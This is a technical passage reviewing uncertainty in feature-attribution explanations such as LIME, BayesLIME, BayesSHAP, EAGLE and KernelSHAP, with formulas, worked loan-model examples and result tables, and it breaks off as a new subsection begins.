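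Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, explain why LIME can need so many perturbations for images. LIME divides a photograph into patches and switches each one off with probability ½. A perturbation with $k$ patches off gets the weight $e^{-k/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which controls how fast the weight falls with distance from the original. At the default width of 0.25, a perturbation with one patch off has a weight of about $10^{-7}$. With 20 patches, about ten are usually off, which gives a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Only about 2 perturbations in 100,000 have at most one patch off, so a run of 1,000 will probably contain none. LIME also penalises large scores, and this penalty dominates the fit when the weights are so small. As a result, the scores are close to zero and their ranking is largely random.

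Tan and colleagues measured this on 100 ImageNet photographs with the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Even with more than 2,000 perturbations, LIME's top-20 lists from runs with different random seeds had an index of about 0.4, so two lists shared 11 or 12 of their 20 patches.

Their remedy is to draw perturbations close to the original and weight them all equally. In the version equivalent to LIME, each patch stays on with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, and the rankings settled after 200 to 400 perturbations. At the default width, however, a given patch is switched off only about once in nine million draws, so nearly every perturbation is the intact photograph. A fit to identical pictures gives similar scores on every run but cannot distinguish the patches, so the high agreement at this setting is weak evidence that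 the scores are informative.

The size of the neighbourhood affects LIME's explanations even without sampling noise. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, created data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six regions. Within each region, three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point in each region. LIME mostly picked the three features that the tree used to separate the regions, even in regions where other features determined the label. When they reduced the spread of the perturbations to a tenth in one region, LIME found the features that determined the label there.

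Wide and narrow kernels both give legitimate explanations, but a wide kernel describes the model's broad structure and a narrow one describes its behaviour near the input. More perturbations would make each explanation more repeatable, but the two would still differ. *Green LIME* (2025) states that it is difficult, if not impossible, to specify a reasonable kernel width when the shape of the model's output is unclear. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists kernel width among LIME's unsolved problems, particularly for inputs with many features.

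Poor fit adds to the sampling noise. In the product model $x_1 x_2$, with the input (2, 3) and the reference (0, 0), switching on $x_1$ adds 6 if $x_2$ is on and nothing if it is off. A linear model can give $x_1$ only one score for both cases, and the best-fitting score depends on how often each case appears in the sample.

### A regression with uncertain coefficients

Slack and colleagues start from LIME's weighted regression and turn it into a statistical model. For a perturbation $z$, again a string of ones and zeros, they write the black-box model's output as

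$$y = \phi^\top z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right).$$

Here $\phi$ contains the scores, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight that LIME or KernelSHAP gives the perturbation, and $\sigma^2$ is now an unknown error variance, not the kernel width. The error $\varepsilon$ is the mismatch between the linear explanation and the black-box model. It is not noise in the usual sense, because the model always returns the same output for the same input. Because the variance is divided by the weight, the explanation must fit closely near the original input but can have larger errors further away.

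A Bayesian analysis also needs priors, distributions that describe the unknown quantities before any data arrive. Slack and colleagues use

$$\phi \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \text{Inv-}\chi^2(n_0, \sigma_0^2).$$

The prior for the scores is centred on zero. The prior for the error variance is a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, where $\sigma_0^2$ is a guess at the variance and $n_0$ is the weight given to that guess. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP set both to $10^{-6}$, so the data almost entirely determine the variance.

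Let $Z$ be the matrix with one perturbation per row, $Y$ the list of $N$ outputs, and $\Pi$ the diagonal matrix of weights. The distribution after seeing the data, called the posterior, then follows from three formulas:

$$V = (Z^\top \Pi Z + I)^{-1}, \qquad \hat\phi = V Z^\top \Pi Y,$$

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left[(Y - Z\hat\phi)^\top \Pi\, (Y - Z\hat\phi) + \hat\phi^\top \hat\phi\right].$$

For a given $\sigma^2$, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\hat\phi$ and covariance $V\sigma^2$, where $s^2$ estimates $\sigma^2$. The matrix $V$ shrinks as the number of perturbations grows, and $s^2$ is large when the linear model fits badly, so a wide interval can result from few perturbations, a poor fit, or both. The formulas require no model runs beyond those that LIME or KernelSHAP already makes.

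As an example, we use the loan model, 2 × income + savings, to explain the score of the applicant rated 14, with the average applicant, rated 9, as the reference input. We measure each output as the rise above 9, so the four possible perturbations have outputs of 0, 2, 3 and 5. With all weights equal to 1, the 95% intervals are as follows.

| Perturbations | Score for income | Score for savings |
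|---|---|---|
| 4 (each combination once) | 1.6 ± 2.6 | 2.1 ± 2.6 |
| 400 (each combination 100 times) | 2.00 ± 0.03 | 2.99 ± 0.03 |

The exact scores are 2 and 3. With four perturbations, the prior pulls both estimates towards zero, and the intervals are so wide that they include both positive and negative values. With 400 perturbations, the prior has almost no influence.

### Score uncertainty and poor fit

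The intervals describe uncertainty about the scores of the best linear explanation, but they do not show how good that explanation is. Slack and colleagues measure its quality separately, using the error term $\varepsilon$. Given the data, $\varepsilon$ follows a Student's t distribution centred on 0, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. With their weak priors, its squared scale is almost exactly $s^2$. They use the height of this distribution at zero, written $P(\varepsilon = 0)$, as the measure of quality, because a tall, narrow peak means that the errors are small.

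Despite the notation, this height is a probability density rather than a probability, so it can exceed 1. With many perturbations and $s^2 = 0.05$, it is about 1.8. The height depends on the units of the output, so it can rank explanations of one model's predictions but has no fixed threshold for a good fit.

Slack (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations For ML*, explains that with enough perturbations, the uncertainty about the scores goes to zero, while the error uncertainty converges to the error of the explanation. In the product model with equal weights, the perturbations have outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 6. The regression as Slack and colleagues write it has no constant term, and with unlimited perturbations its scores settle at 2 and 2, with intervals of zero width. The explanation then predicts 4 for the full input, where the output is 6, and the mean squared error stays at 3, which the intervals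 do not show.

With a limited number of perturbations, the two sources of uncertainty combine. Slack and colleagues ran LIME 1,000 times and BayesLIME once on a linear and a curved function, with 25 and 250 perturbations. LIME's scores varied more between runs for the curved function and with fewer perturbations. The single BayesLIME run gave its widest region for the curved function with 25 perturbations. One BayesLIME run can therefore indicate the spread that would otherwise take many LIME runs to observe.

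### How many more perturbations are needed

The same formulas can predict how much computation an explanation will take. The user chooses a confidence level $\alpha$ and an interval size $W$, and draws a small number $S$ of seed perturbations. The number still to draw, which Slack and colleagues call perturbations-to-go, is

$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi \times \left[\dfrac{W}{\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}\right]^2} - S,$$

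where $s^2$ is the weighted squared error from the seed sample, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight, and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the confidence level, 1.96 for 95%.

The formula comes from an approximation to $V$. If each feature is on half the time, the diagonal entries of $Z^\top \Pi Z$ are about $\bar\pi N/2$ and the off-diagonal entries are about $\bar\pi N/4$. Inverting this matrix gives each score a variance of about $4s^2/(\bar\pi N)$. Setting the variance equal to $(W/1.96)^2$ and solving for $N$ gives the total. For $d$ features, the 4 should strictly be $4d/(d+1)$, which makes little difference when $d = 20$.

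Suppose 100 seed perturbations give a squared error of 0.05 and an average weight of 0.5.

| $W$ | Total perturbations | Still to draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 154 | 54 |
| 0.05 | 615 | 515 |

Slack and colleagues describe $W$ as the maximum width of the interval, but in their formula it equals 1.96 standard deviations, which is half the width. For an interval at most 0.1 wide, a user must therefore set $W$ to 0.05 and draw 615 perturbations instead of 154.

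The prediction also assumes that the squared error in the seed sample is typical of later samples. Slack and colleagues tested the prediction on 100 images of the handwritten digit 4, starting from 200 perturbations. The number required ranged across images from 200 to 5,000 for the loosest target and from 200 to 20,000 for stricter ones. When they drew the predicted number, the intervals were close to the requested size. People usually run LIME with a fixed number of perturbations for every input, which would be more than some of these images need and far too few for others.

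### Focused sampling

When the model is slow, thousands of runs may take too long. Slack and colleagues therefore propose focused sampling, which tries to choose the perturbations that will reduce the uncertainty most:

1. Draw $S$ seed perturbations at random, run the model on them and fit the regression.
2. Draw a pool of $A$ candidate perturbations without running the model on them.
3. For each candidate $z$, calculate how uncertain the explanation is about the model's output there:
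$$\operatorname{var}(\hat y(z)) = (z^\top V z + 1)\, s^2 \,\frac{N}{N - 2}.$$
4. Pick $B$ candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\operatorname{var}(\hat y(z))/\tau)$. A low value of the temperature $\tau$ favours the most uncertain candidates strongly, and a high value makes the choice nearly even.
5. Run the model on those $B$ candidates, add them to the sample and fit the regression again.
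6. Repeat from step 2 until the intervals are narrow enough or the budget runs out.

Within one round, only $z^\top V z$ differs between candidates. In the loan example with four perturbations, it is 0.5 for the candidate with both features on, 0.375 for a candidate with one feature on, and 0 for the candidate with neither. The model's outputs do not appear in $V$, so focused sampling favours feature combinations that the sample covers poorly, rather than those where the model behaves unexpectedly.

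On 100 ImageNet photographs of French bulldogs, the quality measure $P(\varepsilon = 0)$ levelled off within a couple of hundred model runs under focused sampling, but took more than 1,000 under random sampling. Slack and colleagues also used a more direct measure, the sum of absolute differences from the scores given by 10,000 random perturbations. Focused sampling reduced this sum to 0.1 after 300 runs and random sampling after more than 450, so the gain was smaller, at about a third fewer runs.

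That comparison also addresses a possible bias. The best linear fit to a curved function depends on where the sample points lie, so choosing points selectively could change the scores no matter how many are drawn. After about 1,000 runs, the distance from the target was about 0.06, which Slack and colleagues consider extremely small. A large bias is therefore unlikely for these photographs, but it is still possible for models with stronger curvature.

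In *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) identify a different weakness, which is that the formula in step 3 leaves out the candidate's weight $\pi_x(z)$. Suppose a distant candidate has a weight of 0.1 and $z^\top V z = 0.5$, while a nearby one has a weight of 0.9 and $z^\top V z = 0.2$. Focused sampling favors the distant candidate, although the regression will give it little weight. Multiplying $z^\top V z$ by the weight gives 0.05 for the distant candidate and 0.18 for the nearby one, so the nearby one would reduce the uncertainty more.

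### Do the intervals contain the right scores?

A 95% interval should contain the true score 95% of the time. Slack and colleagues checked this for random forests on two tabular datasets, a small neural network for handwritten digits, and VGG16, a standard image classifier. They computed intervals from 100 perturbations and counted how often those intervals contained the scores from 10,000 perturbations.

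| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit (loan applicants) | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet photographs, four classes | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |
| Handwritten digits, seven digits | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |

BayesLIME's intervals are close to the target. BayesSHAP's are less accurate, and on COMPAS they miss 12% of the time instead of 5%. One possible reason is that the statistical model assumes larger errors where the weights are lower. This suits LIME, whose weights fall with distance from the input, because it makes sense to expect larger errors further away. KernelSHAP's weights come from game theory and are lowest for perturbations with about half the features on, where there is no particular reason to expect the linear model to fit worst.

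Coverage also depends on how strong the priors are. For the digit 4, a strong prior that the errors are tiny reduced BayesLIME's coverage to 72.2%, and a strong prior that they are large raised it to 100%. Weak priors hardly changed it.

The more serious limitation is that the test takes as "true" the scores that the same linear explanation gives with 10,000 perturbations, the same weights and the same reference input. The test therefore shows that BayesLIME estimates its own sampling error well, but it could not detect an explanation that converges to misleading scores, such as the 2 and 2 of the product model.

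Slack and colleagues also tested a function that is linear within each quarter of the plane, with different known coefficients in each. They found that scores with narrower intervals tended to be closer to the known coefficients, but they do not report how often the intervals contained those coefficients.

Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, tested how often BayesLIME's intervals contained the true gradient of a complicated formula with sines, cosines and a tangent. The intervals contained it less than 80% of the time unless they were impractically wide. The setting was harder than the one BayesLIME was designed for, because it had only a fixed set of inputs and outputs and could not run the model again, although it was allowed to fit curves as well as straight lines. Ahn and colleagues attribute errors of this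 kind partly to misspecification, meaning that the simple model has the wrong shape for the function. The regression treats the misfit as random noise with mean zero, but the misfit is systematic and does not average out. A gradient is also a different quantity from a LIME score, so the experiment is mainly evidence against treating a BayesLIME interval as a range for the model's true slope.

Another kind of uncertainty arises near a decision boundary, where a small change in the input can change the predicted class. If the boundary is jagged, two patients with nearly the same measurements can receive the same diagnosis but have different top-ranked features. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, tested BayesLIME and BayesSHAP on a two-feature example in which the boundary oscillates rapidly in the middle and is smooth elsewhere.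 Both methods gave nearly uniform uncertainty estimates across the two parts. When Hill and colleagues simplified a classifier of census data in two steps, BayesSHAP's average uncertainty stayed at 0.037. On handwritten digits, BayesLIME's average did fall, from 2.452 to 0.737, as they simplified the network, so the estimates can reflect a model's complexity in some cases. But a narrow interval for one patient does not show that a similar patient would get a similar explanation.

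### Where does the stability gain come from?

Slack and colleagues report that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP are on average 53% more stable than LIME and SHAP. For each of 40 test inputs per dataset, they looked for the nearby input whose scores differed most relative to its distance:

$$\hat L(x_i) = \max_{x_j \text{ near } x_i} \frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert}{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert}.$$

Lower values mean greater stability. The improvement was statistically significant everywhere except for BayesSHAP on German Credit.

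The Bayesian model cannot be the reason for this improvement, because with the same perturbations and weights, the posterior mean $\hat\phi$ is exactly the estimate that LIME or KernelSHAP gives, as Slack and colleagues point out. In the stability experiment, only the Bayesian methods used focused sampling. The 53% improvement is therefore due to focused sampling, perhaps together with other differences between the software packages. The comparison did not include a version of BayesLIME with ordinary random sampling, which would have separated these effects.

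Chugh and colleagues, who developed EAGLE, also tested focused sampling. They explained each of 50 inputs repeatedly, with up to 500 model runs per explanation, and used the Jaccard index to compare the top five features across repeats. A value of 1 means that every repeat gave the same five features.

| Data | LIME | BayesLIME with focused sampling | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
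| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.775 |
| Adult Income | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.822 |
| Magic (telescope data) | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.785 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.825 |

BayesLIME was about as stable as LIME or slightly less stable on the four tabular datasets, and slightly more stable on images. These results do not directly contradict the 53% gain, because Slack and colleagues compared neighbouring inputs, while Chugh and colleagues compared repeated runs on the same input. Still, if focused sampling greatly reduced sampling noise, the improvement should appear in both tests. The large gain may be specific to the settings in which Slack and colleagues measured it.

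### The user study

Slack and colleagues also asked 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science to identify handwritten digits with parts hidden. For each of 15 images, they generated explanations with between about 3 and 3,000 perturbations, then chose the one with the highest $P(\varepsilon = 0)$ for BayesLIME and the one with the highest fidelity, the usual measure of fit, for LIME. They hid the features that each chosen explanation ranked highest, which should make the digit hard to recognise if the explanation is good. Participants guessed wrong 30.7% of the time for BayesLIME and 25.7% for LIME.

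This is modest evidence that $P(\varepsilon = 0)$ is the better rule for choosing an explanation, but the reported statistics are inconsistent. Slack and colleagues give a standard error of 0.003 for each rate, which would put the two rates about 12 standard errors apart, yet their p-value is 0.028. That p-value fits a much larger standard error and a far less certain difference. No participants saw an interval, so the study does not show whether intervals help people judge how far to trust an explanation, a question Slack and colleagues leave to future work.

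### EAGLE and the cost of choosing perturbations

EAGLE keeps the Bayesian regression and changes how it selects perturbations. It picks the candidates with the highest value of $\pi_x(z)\, z^\top V z$, the product that favoured the nearby candidate in the example above. Chugh and colleagues derive this rule from information theory. A new perturbation reduces the entropy of the scores, a measure of overall uncertainty, by

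$$\tfrac{1}{2} \log\bigl(1 + \pi_x(z)\, z^\top V z\bigr),$$

so the candidate with the highest product is the most informative next choice.

EAGLE was more stable than both LIME and BayesLIME on all six datasets in the table. Two other variants of LIME each did better than EAGLE on one dataset, one on COMPAS (0.834) and Tan and colleagues' method on ImageNet (0.920). Part of EAGLE's advantage may come from its prior, which pulls the attribution scores towards zero more strongly as the number of features grows. Chugh and colleagues found that strengthening this prior made the rankings more consistent, up to a point. Stronger shrinkage could make any method's scores more stable.

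They also report that EAGLE needed only 310 to 390 model runs to match the efficiency BayesLIME reached after 500. They measure efficiency by how far the perturbations have shrunk $V$, which is close to what EAGLE selects them to do. Since $V$ does not contain the model's outputs, this does not measure whether the scores are accurate. A more useful result is that, in most cases, EAGLE needed 60 to 240 model runs to be as consistent across repeated explanations as BayesLIME was after 500.

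Selecting perturbations takes time. With 500 perturbations and a random forest for COMPAS, an explanation took 0.11 seconds with LIME, 14.6 seconds with BayesLIME and 8.2 seconds with EAGLE. In the time BayesLIME takes, LIME could process tens of thousands of random perturbations, which would reduce sampling noise far more than carefully selecting 500. Focused sampling and EAGLE make sense when each run of the model is slow or expensive. The credible intervals can be computed without either method, and they add almost no time when the perturbations are random.

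Chugh and colleagues prove that the number of perturbations EAGLE needs grows in proportion to the number of features, and that halving the error takes about four times as many perturbations. The proof assumes that the model's output is linear in the features, apart from random noise, so it covers sampling error but not the error from approximating a nonlinear model with a linear one.

### What the intervals leave out

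Slack and colleagues note that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP share a weakness with the original methods: a linear explanation may be inaccurate if the model is highly nonlinear around the input. The separate error measure can at least help detect this.

The other weakness is vulnerability to deliberate deception, which the error measure may not reveal. Earlier work by Slack and others showed that a model can detect LIME's and SHAP's perturbations as unrealistic inputs and behave differently on them. In one demonstration, a model used only race to classify real defendants but applied a harmless rule to perturbations, and the explanations did not show race as important. Under such an attack, BayesLIME would fit the harmless rule, and if that rule were simple, the intervals would be narrow and the fit would look excellent.

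The intervals also don't account for the choice of reference input. The reference affects the calculation only through the model's outputs, $Y$. The formulas treat those outputs as given and have no term for the outputs another reference would have produced. For the loan model, using an applicant who has nothing as the reference, again with 400 perturbations, gives quite different 95% intervals.

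| Reference input | Score for income | Score for savings |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (4, 1) | 2.00 ± 0.03 | 2.99 ± 0.03 |
| Nothing (0, 0) | 9.95 ± 0.09 | 4.01 ± 0.09 |

The intervals for income are far apart, although each contains the exact score for its own reference. With unlimited perturbations, every interval would have zero width whatever the reference, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the analyst chose a suitable reference.

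Drawing a new reference from background data for each perturbation would not solve this problem, because the regression would treat differences between references as noise around an average. With enough perturbations, the width of the interval for that average would also shrink to zero, even if scores computed against individual references varied widely.

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of the reference by running LIME on photographs with six fills for the missing patches: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the patch's own average colour. Even with more than 2,000 perturbations, the top-ranked patch differed between fills in more than 30% of comparisons (average Jaccard index below 0.7). Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise, because LIME can still be unstable with that many perturbations.

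Tan and colleagues avoid using a reference. One version of their method adds Gaussian noise to the original features instead of switching patches off, so no replacement is needed for a missing patch. The scores then describe how the output responds to small changes around the photograph, much as SmoothGrad does, rather than what each patch contributes compared with its absence. The analyst still has to choose the type and width of the noise, and Tan and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the size of the neighbourhood the user wants to explain.

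## Variation from background samples, estimation and retraining

The credible intervals of BayesLIME and BayesSHAP cover one cause of variation, the random draw of perturbations. SHAP scores also change when the software draws different background data or when somebody retrains the model. Researchers have proposed intervals for each of these cases, but they differ in their estimand, the quantity being estimated. One interval may be for this model's exact scores against these 100 background rows and another for the scores of the best possible model, although both look like a bar with an error line on a chart.

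### Sampling error in KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP fits its regression to $n$ randomly drawn subsets of features, $S_1, \dots, S_n$, and looks for the scores that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Bigl( v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S_j} \phi_i - v(S_j) \Bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \phi_i = v(\text{all features}) - v(\varnothing).$$

The side condition enforces completeness, so the scores pass the completeness check however few subsets the software has drawn.

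For the product model $x_1 x_2$ at the input (2, 3) with the reference (0, 0), the exact scores are both 3. If the software draws only the subset $\{x_1\}$, the regression gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 6. If it draws only $\{x_2\}$, the scores swap. In both cases, each score is off by 3. The standard error after $n$ draws is $3/\sqrt{n}$, as in the earlier example of expected gradients.

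Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, showed how to estimate this error while the software runs. They began with a modified version of KernelSHAP that is easier to analyse. Part of the regression depends only on how the software draws subsets, so the modified version computes that part exactly and estimates only the part that involves the model. Its scores are right on average, and their variance falls in proportion to $1/n$. But they are much noisier than the original's, and on census data the modified version needed about 30 times as many subsets for the same accuracy, so Covert and Lee recommend the original.

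For the original they estimate the variance in batches. The software computes several independent sets of scores from $m$ subsets each, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$, measures how much these sets vary, and scales the result down:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi_n) \approx \frac{m}{n} \operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi_m).$$

This gives each score a 95% interval with almost no extra computation. It also gives a stopping rule, which ends sampling when the largest standard deviation is below some fraction $t$ of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. For example, if the scores run from −1 to 3 and $t$ is 0.01, the largest standard deviation must fall below 0.04. If it is 0.12 after 1,000 subsets, it has to shrink by a factor of 3, which takes nine times as many subsets, or 9,000 in all.

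The scaling assumes that the variance of the original version also falls as $1/n$, which Covert and Lee had checked only by experiment. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved this in *Shapley Values* and showed that the errors approach a normal distribution as $n$ grows. In a test with four features, their formula already matched the spread of 1,000 repeated runs at 256 draws per run, but this was an easy case because four features have only 14 subsets that are neither empty nor complete.

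### Needing fewer subsets

Covert and Lee also suggest drawing subsets in pairs, matching each subset with its complement, which contains all the other features. On four datasets, this cut the number of subsets KernelSHAP needed by a factor of nine on average. In the product model, the complement of $\{x_1\}$ is $\{x_2\}$, and this one pair gives the exact scores, 3 and 3. Mayer and Wüthrich proved more generally that paired sampling is exact when features interact at most two at a time and the sample is varied enough for the regression to have a unique solution.

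KernelSHAP favours very small and very large subsets of features. With ten features, it draws subsets of size 1 nearly three times as often as subsets of size 5. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, instead sample subsets by leverage score, a standard measure of how much each row of data matters to a regression. They proved that a subset of $s$ out of $d$ features has a leverage score of $1/\binom{d}{s}$. Since there are $\binom{d}{s}$ subsets of that size, their method should draw every size equally often.

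Their method, Leverage SHAP, comes with a guarantee. With a number of model evaluations on the order of $d \log(d/\delta) + d/(\varepsilon\delta)$, the estimated scores $\tilde\phi$ satisfy

$$\lVert \tilde\phi - \phi \rVert^2 \le \varepsilon\, \gamma\, \lVert \phi \rVert^2$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The factor $\gamma$ measures how badly a sum of separate feature effects fits the value function, so strong interactions make the guarantee weaker. Analysts do not normally know $\gamma$, and "on the order of" leaves out a constant, so this is a statement about how the work grows with the number of features. It does not supply an interval to print beside a score. In practice the method did well. On eight datasets with tree models, whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute, it reduced the squared error by about half on average compared with the optimised KernelSHAP in the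 standard SHAP software.

The error from sampling subsets of features disappears once the software has tried every subset. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) therefore draws subsets without repeats and estimates the variance with finite-population methods, which account for the share of subsets already seen. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so many tabular models need no subset sampling.

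All of these methods take the value function as given, as Musco and Witter point out. If the software fills in absent features from 100 random rows, Covert and Lee's interval is for the exact scores computed with those 100 rows. A different 100 rows would give different exact scores, and the interval does not account for this variation.

### Sampling error in the background data

A marginal SHAP score is the average of the scores computed against each background row separately, so the usual formula for the standard error of an average applies. If the single-row scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, a random sample of $K$ rows gives a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{K}$.

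Whether that is small enough depends on how close together the scores are. Suppose two features have exact scores of 0.10 and 0.08, with independent, roughly normal errors. The last column of the table shows how often two runs with different background samples would rank them differently.

| Background rows | Standard error of each score | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 13% |
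| 10,000 | 0.003 | Almost never |

An analyst who keeps the scores against each background row can calculate this standard error from one run. KernelSHAP normally averages the model's outputs over the rows before it fits the regression, which discards the variation between rows. Covert and Lee avoid a similar problem for measures of importance over a whole dataset by pairing each random subset with a fresh random example, so that one variance estimate covers both draws. The same method would work for background rows.

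### How often the explanation changes

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations change between runs. One of their cases is a loan applicant whom a model rated as a bad risk with 94% probability. In one run, the three highest-ranked features were the credit amount, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another run with the same model and applicant, the top three were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. This applicant is an extreme case, and for the typical applicant in that dataset, three features made the top three in at least four runs out of five.

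Hwang and colleagues used two random seeds, one for training and selecting the model and the other for drawing the explainer's background rows. They held one seed fixed, varied the other over five runs, and compared all ten pairs of runs for every person in the test set. The second seed does not fully control the draw of feature subsets. This matters on the German Credit data, where KernelSHAP used at most 1,024 of 65,536 subsets, so error from sampling subsets mixes with error from sampling background rows. The other three main datasets have at most ten features, so KernelSHAP could use every subset.

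The study trained five kinds of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, a small neural network and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. The background had 100 rows, as it often does in the official SHAP tutorials. The study tried four ways of building it: drawing rows at random, spreading them evenly over the range of predictions, summarising the data by clustering, and CTE ("compress then explain"), which selects rows that together resemble the full dataset.

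They used three measures of how far two explanations differ. Vector distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between their scores. The Jaccard distance between top-three lists is 1 minus their Jaccard index, so it is 0 when the lists contain the same features and 1 when they share none. Rank-biased overlap compares the two rankings at every depth and gives the most weight to the top ranks.

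To judge whether a distance is large, Hwang and colleagues compared it with two models of random variation. For vector distance, they divided a total score of 0.4 among the features at random, using a Dirichlet distribution. For rankings, they used a Mallows model, which shuffles a common ranking $\pi_0$ so that

$$P(\pi) \propto q^{\,\text{number of feature pairs that } \pi \text{ and } \pi_0 \text{ order differently}} .$$

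With $q = 0.4$, each reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.4. The threshold is the lowest average distance found across a range of settings for both models.

Here are the results for FT-Transformer, as shares of all pairs of runs in which only the explainer seed varied.

| Dataset | People | Features | Top feature differs, random rows | Top feature differs, CTE | Top-three set differs, random rows |
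|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 4.4% | 4.9% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 32.0% | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, which records serious late payments, the top feature differed among the five runs for 67.7% of people. Yet the share of pairs whose vector distance exceeded the threshold rounded to 0% on every dataset, which Hwang and colleagues call an illusion of stability.

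The contrast is partly due to the thresholds. With the study's settings, the vector threshold for ten features is about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance between an explanation from 100 random rows and one from the full training data was only 0.006 to 0.010. The random model always distributes a total of 0.4, but only 6.7% of people in this dataset paid seriously late, so most predicted risks are low and there is little to distribute. The top-three threshold is stricter. Replacing one of the three features gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, so any change in the set exceeds the threshold. The figures for the top feature involve no threshold and are the clearest evidence in the study.

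The size of the problem varies by dataset. On German Credit and Diabetes, the top feature was the same in about 95% of pairs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the scores on Give Me Some Credit are close together, so small errors change their order. In the invented example above, a gap of 0.02 was small enough for two runs to disagree 43% of the time.

Using more background rows reduces this variation. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it fell to about zero when the background was the whole training set of 313 people, since the background was no longer sampled. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs from the two neural models still differed with the full training set as background, because of the subset sampling. Computing time also grows with the number of rows, and explaining 9,000 people with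 100 rows already took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

Sampling error from both rows and feature subsets is hard to avoid when a model has many features. Hwang and colleagues explained models of heart rhythm data with 278 features, using 100 rows and 1,024 subsets. The top feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs, and the set of top three features differed in about 80%.

Switching to conditional scores did not remove the variation either. For FT-Transformer on the Diabetes dataset, the top feature differed in 5.2% of pairs with conditional scores and 7.1% with marginal scores, though the two estimators also used different amounts of sampling.

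### Confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues found that explanations were generally more stable for confident predictions (above 90% or below 10%) than for uncertain ones (between 40% and 60%). On Give Me Some Credit, however, the rankings for confident predictions were sometimes less stable with several kinds of model.

Completeness suggests why a confident prediction close to the average can have a less stable feature ranking than an uncertain one far from it. If a person's predicted risk is 2% and the average is 7%, the ten feature scores must sum to −5 percentage points. Unless large positive and negative scores cancel, all ten will be small and close together, and a small sampling error can reorder them.

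### K-means backgrounds

To save time, practitioners often summarise the background data by K-means clustering, which groups similar rows and replaces each group with its centre. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, explanations based on 100 such centres hardly varied between runs, but they often poorly approximated the scores against the full training data. For decision trees on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the set of top three features differed from the one obtained with the full data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows and 16% for CTE.

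This happens because the model's output at an average person usually differs from the average of its outputs. For example, suppose a model returns 1 for debts above 10 and 0 otherwise, and 60% of people in the background data owe nothing while 40% owe 15. The average output is 0.4, so an applicant who owes 15 gets a debt score of 0.6. The average debt is 6, which the SHAP software rounds to the nearest value in the data, 0. With that single centre as the background, the same applicant's debt score is 1 on every run.

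Random rows give noisy estimates of the scores against the whole dataset, whereas K-means gives precise scores against a different background and so estimates a different quantity. Hwang and colleagues make this distinction and describe the gap as divergence from a reference rather than as error. Someone who wants to compare an applicant with 100 typical profiles could defend the K-means scores. But most people who use K-means presumably want the scores against the whole dataset, and for them its low variation is misleading.

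### Intervals that allow for retraining

A bank that audits its own model has only that model to explain, but a scientist who wants to learn about the world has a harder problem, because another model might predict equally well and have different attribution scores. Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of retraining by varying the training seed instead of the explainer seed. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did, while on the two large ones the background rows had the larger effect.

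*But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) constructs intervals for the explanation of the unknown best model in a chosen class. If the class contains the true relationship between the features and the outcome, these intervals are for the explanation of that relationship.

One way to estimate uncertainty is to refit the model many times on resampled data and report the range of scores, but this range can miss the true scores when features are highly correlated. Marx and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. The range was meant to contain the true scores 95% of the time but did so only 51% of the time. In an example where only one of the two correlated features affected the outcome, the fitted models consistently gave that feature too little credit. Refitting repeats this bias, so the scores agree with one another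 but are all wrong in the same direction.

They propose three alternatives.

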